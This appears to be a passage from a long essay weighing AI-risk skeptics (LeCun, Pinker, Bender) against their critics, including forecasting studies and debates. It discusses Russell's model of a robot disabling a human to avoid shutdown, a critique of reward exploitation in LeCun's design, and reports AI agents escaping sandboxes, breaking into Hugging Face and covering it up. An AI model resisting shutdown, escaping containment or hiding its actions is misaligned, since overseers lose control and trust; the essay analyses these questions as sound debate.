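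In *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, machine learning researcher David Krueger asks why so many of his colleagues ignore AI risk. He answers that nobody can examine every alarming claim, so people use rules of thumb to decide which ones deserve their time, and "on some level, they may be right". He lists eight such rules, and the case for AI risk can fail many of them, depending on how someone first hears about it. The list is generous to skeptics because it explains how a sensible person could dismiss the risk argument without reading it, but it gives them no argument against any of the premises.

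### Skepticism as a kind of error

Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic experts on AI risk, has surveyed skeptical arguments twice. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists about 35 objections in six categories, making it one of the fullest collections available. But before presenting them, he explains why people hold them. He says skeptics may lack expertise, have expertise in the wrong field, be unfamiliar with the literature, have met only weak versions of the risk argument, or have money and careers at stake. He also compares AI risk denial to climate change denial, and introduces the objections by saying it is important to understand the "denialists' mindset".

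He is not always hostile to skeptics. He calls them "very smart, ethical human beings", and accepts that doubt about future superintelligence counts as skepticism because the evidence is weaker than it is for existing systems. Critics also gave him some provocation, and he fills a long paragraph with their insults, including "technopanic" and "mental masturbation". But he applies his standards unevenly. He cites open letters signed by thousands of leading practitioners as evidence of a consensus, yet lists "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" under biased objections.

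Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, as an example of how professional skeptics are predisposed to question everything. This framing can hide Shermer's argument, which is that doomsday scenarios require a long series of events and that there is no doomsday if any one of them fails to happen. This is a serious point, and Carlsmith's method of multiplying probabilities takes it into account.

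Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) also discuss this point in a longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*, which sorts the objections "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". They reply that Shermer is incorrect because AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. This doesn't answer him, because present harms don't show that every step on the way to extinction will happen.

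Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy deal just as briefly with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Shah expects AI systems to have smaller failures before any that could cause extinction, and expects people to learn from the smaller ones. They reply that this "is not necessarily true", and that it is prudent to prepare for the worst. They may be right that it is prudent, but Shah's claim was about what is likely. Their classification treats every objection as a mistake, which leaves little room for finding out that one of them is correct.

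### Eight weeks of argument

A better test of mutual understanding is to bring the two sides together and ask each to explain the other's view. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. For eight weeks the participants argued on a forum and in video calls, summarized each other's views, and looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030.

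Neither group changed its forecasts much. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited new interest in AI policy rather than anything the skeptics had said. Resolving one of the best cruxes, whether evaluators would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown, would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

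Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the disagreement, because each group could summarize the other's best arguments well. In a final survey, participants named the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics' own answers fall into six categories, and the concerned group's summary of the skeptical case covers some of these better than others.

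| What the skeptics argued | Did the concerned group mention it? |
|---|---|
| Many things would all have to go wrong by 2100 | Yes |
| Killing everyone is hard | Yes |
| Theory deserves little weight without real examples | Yes |
| People will probably solve alignment and control | Roughly, as the claim that people have controlled other dangerous technologies |
| Little evidence shows that AI would want to harm large numbers of people | Only in passing |
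| 2100 is too soon for AI that dangerous | Only in passing |

The skeptics came closer, reproducing five of the concerned group's six main arguments. Neither result proves much, since people asked for three arguments will leave some out. Still, the concerned group barely mentioned two of the skeptics' arguments, and one of them, the doubt about whether AI would want to do harm, is central for LeCun.

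The two groups also prepared unequally. The organizers asked the skeptics to read a series of essays by Karnofsky and other material on the risk, and held three question sessions for them with experts. They describe no matching reading for the concerned group. The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31, though much of the difference came from time the skeptics chose to spend on their forecasts. The organizers had good reason to assign the extra reading, because critics of an earlier tournament had complained that superforecasters didn't know the case for AI risk. Others had complained that the experts rarely talked to thoughtful skeptics, and a list of skeptical reading for the concerned group could have helped with that. But it isn't obvious which skeptical text would have been the counterpart to Karnofsky's series.

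The researchers judged the summaries themselves. They didn't ask participants whether the other side had understood them, though some participants said, unprompted, that it hadn't. The exercise therefore falls short of an ideological Turing test.

The study found that the skeptics and the concerned group agreed on more than one would expect from their headline forecasts. Both groups thought that AI would very probably outperform humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause an outcome such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. They disagreed much more about speed. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450.

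### Studies that tested knowledge of one side

Field's survey did not test whether experts knew the skeptics' ideas. The 111 respondents, about a tenth of those invited, reported how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Each then read one of four texts. Three warned about dangerous technology and the fourth was a neutral news article, so nobody read a case for skepticism. Respondents who knew little about AI safety tended to worry little, and Field took this as a sign that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

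The main finding is also weaker than it sounds. According to Field's abstract, only 21 percent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. The full results show that 21 percent knew it at least fairly well, and that 63 percent had at most heard of it. Familiarity with the term correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Reading the warnings did little to change anyone's opinion, but the passage was short, which makes this a weak test.

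Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning. A skeptic who concluded from this that worry comes from not knowing how engineers build AI would be making the same inference in reverse, with no better support.

A Harvard event in March 2026 was one-sided in a different way. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a talk by Soares about his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin moderated and raised counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety, and he and Soares call the conversation two-sided. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts,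 none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

Kestin may have put the objections well, but he was not there to defend them. There was no second event where a committed skeptic appeared with Soares, so we can't tell from the numbers how much of the change came from the strength of Soares's case and how much from the lack of an opponent.

### One method for both sides

The most even-handed attempt of the past two years to restate both sides' arguments is *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025). It applied the same procedure to optimists and pessimists who had appeared on Lex Fridman's long-running interview podcast. Language models extracted each speaker's conclusions and premises, including unstated ones, and labeled every premise as a fact, forecast, definition, value or claim about causes. Two people checked 200 of these reconstructions and had no objection to 196.

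On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. Most of the basic disagreements were about causes (40 percent) or forecasts (26 percent), with fewer about present facts (19 percent) or values (11 percent). The researchers don't judge whether any premise is true. They also didn't ask the speakers whether they accepted the reconstructions, so some may be unfaithful.

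Across all AI-related topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. At least on this podcast, the optimists' arguments were nearly as elaborate as their opponents', so a sympathetic writer would have had plenty of material to restate.

The optimists' arguments were more scattered when Koçak and colleagues grouped together those that relied on the same mechanism. On how quickly decisive AI could arrive, the pessimists' 35 arguments fell into five groups and the optimists' 21 into eight. On whether people can engineer control, the pessimists' 35 arguments fell into eight groups and the optimists' 29 into twelve. The pattern reverses on human misuse of AI, where the pessimists disagreed about what would go wrong.

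### Why the gap exists

These figures support the common explanation that skeptics reach the same conclusion through different arguments. Improving Pinker's argument doesn't strengthen Cowen's, whereas improving Carlsmith's helps almost everyone who believes in the risk. But this can't be the whole explanation. If Barnett and colleagues are right, the risk side has no standard text either, yet its members have produced several careful versions of their case.

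Pinker's November essay is long, and Narayanan and Kapoor followed a long essay with a guide to reading it, so it is less convincing to say that skeptics write too little. Many other skeptics write only a few paragraphs on the subject. Krueger's rules of thumb help to explain why, since people won't spend long refuting a claim they think deserves little attention.

The biggest cause is probably that people worried about AI risk have more reason to do the work. Anyone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction has good reason to spend years getting the argument right and to pay others to help. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on AI risk, paid for the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, and its staff recommended concerned participants and some of the reading. Most skeptics would gain little from a similar effort. The exceptions are people whose own work is under attack,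 like the founders of Mechanize, who wrote a long reply.

The skeptics' arguments may also be weaker. Some of their forecasts have been wrong. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that level in 2025. However, the experts' date was also too late, and a forecaster who was wrong about mathematics can still be right about extinction. The number of times people have restated an argument doesn't show how good it is, because an argument that nobody has tried to improve will usually look weaker than it needs to.

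None of these studies measured the gap itself. They did not count how often writers on each side have restated the other's arguments, test whether worried experts know the best skeptical work, or examine how newcomers respond to a strong case for skepticism. Rosenberg and colleagues already had each side's summaries of the other. They could have learned more by mixing these, unsigned, with the originals and asking participants which ones their own side had written.

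## LeCun and Pinker on intelligence, goals and dominance

LeCun has argued since at least 2016 that AI will not try to take over, so his critics have had ten years to get his argument right. He has made this harder by usually giving the argument in a paragraph or two, often with a joke or an insult. Pinker shares some of LeCun's premises and adds his own argument about the nature of intelligence.

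### Cars without brakes

In February 2016 LeCun wrote on Facebook that robots could take over the world only through "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and a total disregard for safety. He compared this to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no seat belts, no brakes and no way to turn it off. If somebody did build a malevolent general AI, he wrote, others could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. He argued that the narrow AI would win if both had equal computing power, because the general AI would have to use some of its resources to take over the world. LeCun enclosed the whole post in mock tags marking it as not really serious.

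Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, pointed out two mistakes LeCun had made about the other side's views. LeCun wrote that any danger was decades away as though his opponents disagreed, but Muehlhauser and Bostrom had been saying the same thing. LeCun also described the danger as a malevolent AI, but Muehlhauser didn't know anyone who worried about malevolence. The worry was that a system would damage things its goal doesn't mention. Muehlhauser quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares such a system to the genie who gives you exactly what you ask for.

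Muehlhauser assumed that the narrow AI was the joke and did not respond to it. But LeCun used the same idea three years later in a list of serious replies, so by reading him generously, Muehlhauser had left an argument unanswered.

That list came out of an article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, which argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence doesn't produce that drive, they wrote, "any more than horns do". LeCun, Zador, Russell, Bengio and others then debated the article on Facebook in 2019. A LessWrong user preserved the thread as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, and it contains one of the fullest statements of LeCun's view.

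### The coffee robot

Russell answered with a simple mathematical model. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A person may switch it off on the way, but the robot can first press a button that disables the person. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person will switch the robot off with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so it presses the button however small *p* is. It does this without needing to be given hatred, ambition or a survival instinct.

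LeCun didn't dispute the calculation. He said he understood the argument, but that it would matter only in "a fantasy world" where people were smart enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". A safeguard in this model would be a penalty *c* for disabling a person. Pressing the button is then worth 1 − *c*, and the robot doesn't press it whenever *c* is larger than *p*. A designer who thinks of this harm can easily make the penalty large enough. Russell was worried about harms that designers don't think of. He compared them to what economists call externalities, such as pollution that doesn't appear in a company's accounts.

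LeCun had other defenses:

- The robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.
- Designers can add new terms to the objective when they see bad behavior.
- Even a superintelligent machine is physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a person.
- A machine built only to stop a rogue AI will beat it, because specialized machines beat general ones.

Zador added that killing people is only one of many ways to avoid being switched off, and an unnatural one. He compared it to picking 642 and −638 as two numbers that add up to four, which works but which hardly anyone would do. He gave an impenetrable force field around the off switch as one of the more natural alternatives. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent.

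Russell and LeCun also drew opposite conclusions from the history of Facebook, where LeCun worked. The company once designed its system to maximize clicks, then later stopped. Russell thought this showed that clever people do put the wrong objective into a very powerful system, while LeCun found it unremarkable because the company had noticed the problem and fixed it. The example supports both of them, since Facebook did make the mistake but survived it.

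LeCun then said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict all the effects of an objective, so people must be able to change it and must do so when problems appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to threaten humanity and had a bad objective that nobody could modify. This disagreement is much narrower than the one about horns. Bengio answered that as systems become more powerful, each mistake does more harm and leaves less time to react.

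A later review by the AI safety researcher who writes as TurnTrout complained that nobody in the thread realized they should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is the best strategy. Russell built his model so that this is certain. His model refutes the claim that a machine needs a survival instinct to have a reason to protect itself, but it doesn't show how many real systems resemble the robot.

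### The argument in three premises

In 2023 LeCun wrote in a post on Twitter that humans would remain the "apex species" even after AI became more intelligent than they are. Together with the 2019 thread, it allows a faithful reconstruction of his argument:

1. The drive to dominate comes from evolution, which gave it to social animals such as chimpanzees, baboons and wolves. It does not come from intelligence. Orangutans are smart but not social, and they don't have it.
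2. An AI's objectives come from its designers.
3. Designers can constrain those objectives, test them on a small scale and correct them step by step before a system becomes dangerous.

AI can therefore become much smarter than people and still work for them. LeCun compares such AI to the staff of a politician or business leader, who are often smarter than their boss but mostly don't want the boss's job.

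The usual reply to the first premise is instrumental convergence. Even if only evolution produces a *drive* to dominate, almost any goal can give a system a *reason* to gain power. LeCun answered in 2019 that such reasons influence behavior much less than built-in drives do, or else orangutans would try to dominate too. The orangutan example is weak evidence, because an orangutan could gain very little by trying to take over a forest. Its behavior doesn't show what an animal with better prospects would do.

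Language models raise a different problem for the first premise. They learn from an enormous amount of writing by people with evolved drives, so a model could pick up something like a wish for power by imitation, without evolving itself and without anyone deciding to put it there. In 2026, one LessWrong user who had defended LeCun added a note saying that, for this reason, naively attributing human traits to AI had turned out to be more accurate than people expected. Barnett and colleagues' reply to Yudkowsky, that blackmail is a human failing, also supports this explanation. The reply may count against the idea of "alien drives", but it doesn't support LeCun's argument.

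The third premise can survive both objections. If designers can find and remove a dangerous tendency in time, it doesn't much matter whether the tendency came from instrumental reasoning or from imitation. Repeating the coffee robot example therefore doesn't address the premise LeCun relies on most.

### What Byrnes thinks the crux is

In June 2023 LeCun told reporters that the idea of an existential threat from AI was "preposterously ridiculous", according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. The same month, he and Melanie Mitchell debated Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark on whether AI research poses an existential threat, as part of the Munk Debates, a public debate series.

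Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, wrote one of the most careful analyses of the event. His *Munk AI debate* describes five ways in which the two sides talked past each other. One concerned LeCun in particular, who suggested that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem, while his opponents wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. Byrnes compares this to fire in a city. An outside observer can reasonably say that fires rarely spread, but the fire chief has to think about the danger all the time, because that is why they rarely spread.

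Byrnes also criticized his own side. He thought Bengio came close to conceding that AI is worth worrying about only if superhuman systems could arrive within 20 years. He also noticed that the two skeptics disagreed. LeCun thought that human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, perhaps through his own research, while Mitchell expected LeCun's research program to fail and ruled out dangerous AI for the foreseeable future. A reply to one of them may therefore not answer the other.

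According to Byrnes, the biggest reason he and LeCun disagree is that LeCun believes he already knows, at least in outline, how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes thinks that if LeCun came to doubt this, many of LeCun's other points would fail too. For example, using good AI to stop bad AI works only if somebody knows how to build a good one.

Byrnes had examined that outline a month earlier in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's paper describes a machine that predicts the results of its actions and picks those that will cause it the least "discomfort". A fixed part of the machine, the intrinsic cost module, calculates the discomfort. LeCun suggests the module could include something like pain, hunger and curiosity, along with pleasure in human company and a dislike of human suffering.

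Byrnes objects that pain, hunger and curiosity all give the machine reasons to want control. A robot that dislikes having a low battery and suspects its owner may not recharge it would do better if it could get power without asking. He adds that removing these three drives wouldn't be enough, because useful goals such as designing a better solar cell can have the same effect.

The second objection is that nobody knows how to build drives that would make an AI kind. LeCun's paper describes these drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how they would work. He imagines people watching videos recorded by a robot and scoring each frame on whether nearby humans are happy, whether anyone is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the scores and build it permanently into the cost module. The network might give the highest possible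 score to a scene in which the robot has strapped people to beds and keeps them on heroin while they thank it repeatedly.

Byrnes doesn't claim that the robot would certainly do this. He argues more generally that the network has to score situations unlike any it saw in training, while the rest of the machine searches for situations that the network will score highly, so the search will tend to find the network's mistakes. Bengio had raised a similar difficulty in 2019, when LeCun proposed using one AI system to set another's objectives. Bengio replied that a system trained against a fixed judge tends to settle on one narrow kind of output that the judge scores highly.

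This is strong criticism of the sketch, but Byrnes admits that LeCun might have meant something else. One reader objected that the cost module would receive the machine's own representation of the world, not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might reduce one of the problems but doubted it would remove it. Another reader suggested changes to LeCun's design in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*. This is one of the few cases where someone who works on alignment tried to repair a skeptic's proposal as well as refute it.

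LeCun's paper also seems to conflict with his public argument. In public he says that AI will lack the drives evolution gave us, but in the paper he proposes building in hunger and pain, and expects such machines to have the equivalent of emotions. In 2019 he said that people must be able to update an AI's objectives, but in the paper he writes that the intrinsic cost module "must be immutable". He could reconcile these by saying that neither the machine nor an intruder can change the module while it runs, but its makers can replace it in the next version. The makers would then have to keep their ability to replace it, and a machine with a goal has a reason to interfere with that ability.

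### Calling LeCun a troll

Other readers decided that LeCun had no real argument. After he argued with Yudkowsky on Twitter in the spring of 2023, one LessWrong commenter called him a troll without a thought-out position on AI risk. Others suggested that his salary at Meta kept him from understanding the problem, or that he was waging an "infowar" on the company's behalf. Russell had earlier told *Vanity Fair* that LeCun's view of self-preservation was "simply and mathematically false", and that people had explained this to him "in very simple terms". LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid.

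The 2019 thread is good evidence against these explanations. LeCun described the coffee argument correctly, answered it, and identified a remaining disagreement close to the one Byrnes found four years later. Byrnes assumed that all four debaters mostly believed what they said, and added "Call me naïve." His reading also fits what LeCun has said since, which includes an engineering proposal that someone who was only trolling would not have needed. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) quotes a statement from February in which LeCun insists that AI must, "by construction", pursue the goals people give it and obey its safety guardrails.

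A commenter on the Twitter quarrel offered a reading that doesn't depend on the design. LeCun had said that, at worst, people would fail to make AI safe and so wouldn't deploy it. The commenter suggested separating "there is no threat" from "we will see the threat and stop". The second claim depends on how much warning people will get and whether companies like Meta would stop.

LeCun is partly to blame for the bad readings. In his "apex species" post, he calls equating intelligence with dominance the main fallacy in the debate, though Russell had told him four years earlier that his own argument didn't rely on that. LeCun has also kept saying that a machine would take over only if it were specifically designed to. One sympathetic LessWrong user thought he was mainly addressing the public, since many people do imagine something like the Terminator. That could justify a magazine article about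 the Terminator, but it is a poor excuse when he is answering Yudkowsky or Russell directly.

By October 2026, LeCun was attributing his opponents' views to their psychology. He told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, a movement that has long been concerned with AI risk. He called the movement "super toxic", said its followers in AI companies suffered from "paranoia", and described Amodei as "deluded". Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, notes that Amodei denies being an effective altruist. LeCun also called talk of extinction the worst marketing campaign imaginable, which contradicts the skeptics who think it is a sales pitch.

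### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a serious test of LeCun's third premise. OpenAI was running the agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate them from the outside world, and they got out. Even Sharp (2026), who found much of September's alarm about AI absurd, writes in *Some of All Fears* that the agents "broke containment during testing".

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about this and similar incidents. He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents totally preventable and said that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also held OpenAI's management responsible, and that a safety researcher at OpenAI had criticized AI companies' grasp of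 security in the same week.

Geoffrey Hinton gave the opposing explanation a few days before LeCun's interview. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), he says that AI systems are currently concerned mainly with achieving whatever goal people give them, and that they may derive subgoals that lead them to want to get rid of people. On this view, the sandbox doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out, only how they managed it.

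The two explanations are closer than they look. If the agents broke into another company's computers to do what OpenAI had asked, they behaved like Russell's coffee robot. They found a harmful way to do their task that nobody had ruled out. Their attempts to cover up the attack fit Hinton's account better, since it is hard to believe anyone asked for that. But LeCun is right that stronger walls would have stopped this attack, and his explanation doesn't require the agents to want anything beyond their task.

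His explanation is harder to reconcile with his 2019 argument that no one smart enough to build such powerful machines would be foolish enough to leave out the safeguards. Now he says that some of the most advanced AI companies did roughly that. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own agents, so it wasn't one company's lapse. The agents were far from superintelligent, and LeCun could say that people will be more careful when more is at stake. But "totally preventable" means only that somebody could have prevented the attack, while the third premise has to mean that people usually will prevent such attacks.

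The first of LeCun's two better replies is that these agents weren't built the way he recommends. In a January interview at Davos, he said that agents based on language models were "a recipe for disaster", according to a summary of the interview (*Yann LeCun*, 2026). Six months later that looked like a good prediction. He also said at Davos that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence and that AI needs a completely different approach (Fortune, 2026). His new company, AMI Labs, is working on one.

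So LeCun seems to think that today's systems are hard to control but too limited to threaten humanity, and that later systems will be more capable but safe by design. He needs both claims to be true. The first has become harder to believe now that a language model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, though excelling at mathematics isn't the same as having humanlike intelligence. The second depends on a design that Byrnes has criticized in detail, and on other companies adopting it. If they keep making language-model agents more powerful instead, a safe alternative in LeCun's laboratory won't protect anyone.

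The other reply is that engineers learn from failures. LeCun wrote in 2019 that early jetliners lost wings and early cars had no seat belts. On this view, companies can now build better sandboxes. The same premise repaired Cowen's argument, but LeCun holds it himself, so nobody needs to add it for him. His account will look better if companies fix the leaks and break-ins become rarer even as agents become more capable, while Hinton's will look better if agents keep finding new ways out or get better at hiding what they have done.

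### Pinker's case

Pinker criticized the risk argument in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. His latest exchange with Alexander began on September 20, 2026, when Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that formal debates reward zingers and reduce a complex issue to two sides. He offered four arguments in writing instead. Alexander replied on October 6, and Pinker answered in November with an essay that takes most of an hour to read.

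Across the book, the letters and his other recent remarks, Pinker makes these main points:

- **Intelligence is not a single quantity.** It consists of mechanisms that are good at some problems and bad at others, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.
- **Intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power.** In 2022 he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination".
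- **Competent builders would test what they build.** *Enlightenment Now* finds it incredible that people could be brilliant enough to create an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it.
- **Nobody can calculate the odds of extinction.** He calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, picks out.
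- **Talk of doom may be counterproductive**, even though AI has real dangers.

The points about power and testing are close to LeCun's first and third premises, and the same objections apply. The complaint about the odds has some force against anyone who reports a guess as if it were a measurement. But if nobody can calculate the risk, nobody can show that it is tiny. The last point is about the effects of the warnings, and the warnings could be correct even if they do harm.

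The remaining point, about intelligence, was the first of the four in Pinker's letter and is the most distinctive part of his case. *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) suggests sympathetically that it comes from his research on verbs. Pinker explained the past tense with two mechanisms, a rule that turns "walk" into "walked" and a memory that stores irregular forms like "went". Someone who has spent years explaining one small ability by its mechanisms is likely to ask which mechanism would let a superintelligence do what people fear.

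### Which part Alexander answers

Alexander quotes the argument in full and replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no good reason to think it will do so just below the human level.

Alexander then defends the idea that intelligence can be general. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists call *g* and that Pinker himself has written about. Alexander cites studies that found similar patterns in rats, other primates and birds. AI seems to follow the pattern too, since the models that are best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training.

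This is a good answer to the claim that intelligence can't be ranked or extrapolated, but it doesn't refute the claim that intelligence consists of many mechanisms. Abilities may improve together because developers give each new model more data and computing power, which helps many mechanisms at once. But the risk argument doesn't need a single mechanism. Robbins asks of Alexander's superintelligence, "Smarter at what?" Carlsmith's answer, that it would be smarter at the tasks that bring power, is reasonable.

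Progress from one GPT to the next does much less to answer the other half of Pinker's argument, about observation and experiment. Alexander's most impressive example is the Navier–Stokes problem, which a mathematician can solve without making new observations. It shows that AI can reason extremely well from what people already know, but not that AI can work out how a new virus will spread or whether a new factory will run, because the answers may depend on facts that nobody has yet observed. Even a machine that was a thousand times better at reasoning would have to wait for the results of experiments, such as those that involve growing cells.

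The limit on experiments is weaker in some areas than in others. An AI learning to break into computers can test an idea in seconds, and one learning to persuade people can observe the results of a huge number of conversations. An AI could also hire people or use robots to run physical experiments. In the "AI 2027" scenario that Pinker quotes in November, the AI cures most diseases and ends poverty with human approval before it turns on people, which gives it ample opportunity to experiment openly.

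Pinker's argument therefore needs another premise to show that a takeover is unlikely. The premise is that nobody can acquire the knowledge needed to overpower humanity without slow physical experiments, and that people would recognize the purpose of those experiments in time to stop them. Hanania, a political writer who discussed alignment with Pinker by email, has made a related argument that intelligence has diminishing returns. This fits with the added premise, since extra intelligence won't help much without the necessary data.

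The repaired argument is a serious objection to stories in which an AI transforms the world after a week of thinking. It is weaker against a slow takeover by systems that people trust with their laboratories, factories and computer networks. To answer it, Alexander would have to show either that hacking and persuasion are enough to gain lasting control or that people would let AI run the dangerous experiments without understanding them, and better scores for GPT-9 wouldn't settle either question.

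### Pinker's predictions and his picture of the other side

Alexander accuses Pinker of doubting, at each stage, that AI would get much more intelligent than it already was. He dates the first such prediction to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. A clearer case is from 2022. Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and add another. Alexander expected larger models to overcome failures like this and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could answer the trophy question.

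In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't then infer that somebody who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. "I doubt it will improve exponentially," he said. Whether progress has been exponential depends on the measure, but it has been very fast by almost any standard, so his doubt now looks misplaced.

These mistakes count against Pinker's use of the theory more than against the theory itself. He could have said that intelligence consists of many mechanisms and still expected engineers to improve most of them. Instead he treated particular blunders as signs of lasting limits, and the limits disappeared within a few years. None of the failed predictions that Alexander describes in detail concerned physical experiments, so they are weak evidence about that part of the argument.

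Pinker's account of his opponents also has problems. He writes that they imagine a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience", but Carlsmith's argument doesn't require omniscience, and a system could fall far short of it and still outwit people. In his September letter, Pinker's example of a preposterous scenario is an AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. Bostrom did make this thought experiment famous, but it is one of the easiest to ridicule. By treating it as typical, Pinker attacks what Aikin and Casey call a weak man, especially since the later version by Ngo and his coauthors doesn't require anyone to choose a silly goal.

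Pinker chose a fairer target in November, "AI 2027", a detailed scenario that Alexander helped to write. He quotes it at length and mentions that the extinction comes in one of its endings, the "race" ending. He also gives Alexander's estimate of the risk as a range, from one in five to one in three, rather than quoting only the higher figure.

But he then remarks that 2027 is about six weeks away and that the forecasters who wrote the scenario had considered it the most likely year. A reader could easily conclude that they expected humanity to die in 2027. That was the year for the arrival of extremely capable AI. In the passage Pinker quotes, the AI releases its biological weapons in mid-2030.

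## Bender on language models and meaning

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that language models don't mean anything by the text they produce, whereas LeCun and Pinker make arguments about what intelligent machines would want and be able to do. Her phrase for them, "stochastic parrots", has become a general way to dismiss AI. The argument comes mainly from one paper and the phrase from another, and neither discusses whether AI could take control from humanity.

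### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) object to researchers' claims that language models "understand" text. They argue that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. Understanding is the process of getting from an expression to the intent. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window, which is not a piece of language. Intents can also concern abstract things, such as bank accounts or imaginary worlds.

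Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict text. Its training data contain many examples of *e* and none of *i*, so they conclude that it can't learn how the two are related.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands connected by a telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and knows no English, but is very good at detecting statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

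1. A makes small talk. O's replies only have to be coherent, so A may notice nothing.
2. A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on. O doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. But B used to praise messages with similar wording, so O sends "Cool idea, great job!" If A is satisfied, it is because she has supplied the meaning herself.
3. A bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she is talking about, and would be found out if the bear didn't eat her first.

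Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

A second thought experiment, which makes the gap in the data easier to see, involves a model that has read all the Java code on the website GitHub but has never seen what any program does when it runs. They write that asking this model to run a program would be unfair. Their point is that the model hasn't learned what the code means, because anyone who knows what Java code means can run it.

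The paper defines meaning in a way that rules it out for any system with no link to anything outside language, so no experiment could show that such a system has it. The paper also predicts that such a system will eventually reveal that it lacks meaning, because people constantly talk about new things, and experiments can refute this prediction.

Bender and Koller also concede a lot. They say a system could learn meaning to the extent that its data include something besides form, such as photographs or signs of whether a conversation succeeded. They accept that code on GitHub includes tests that pair inputs with outputs, and that a learner able to interpret these would have "partial grounding". They also say that what language models learn from form is very useful in applications.

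### What the parrots paper is about

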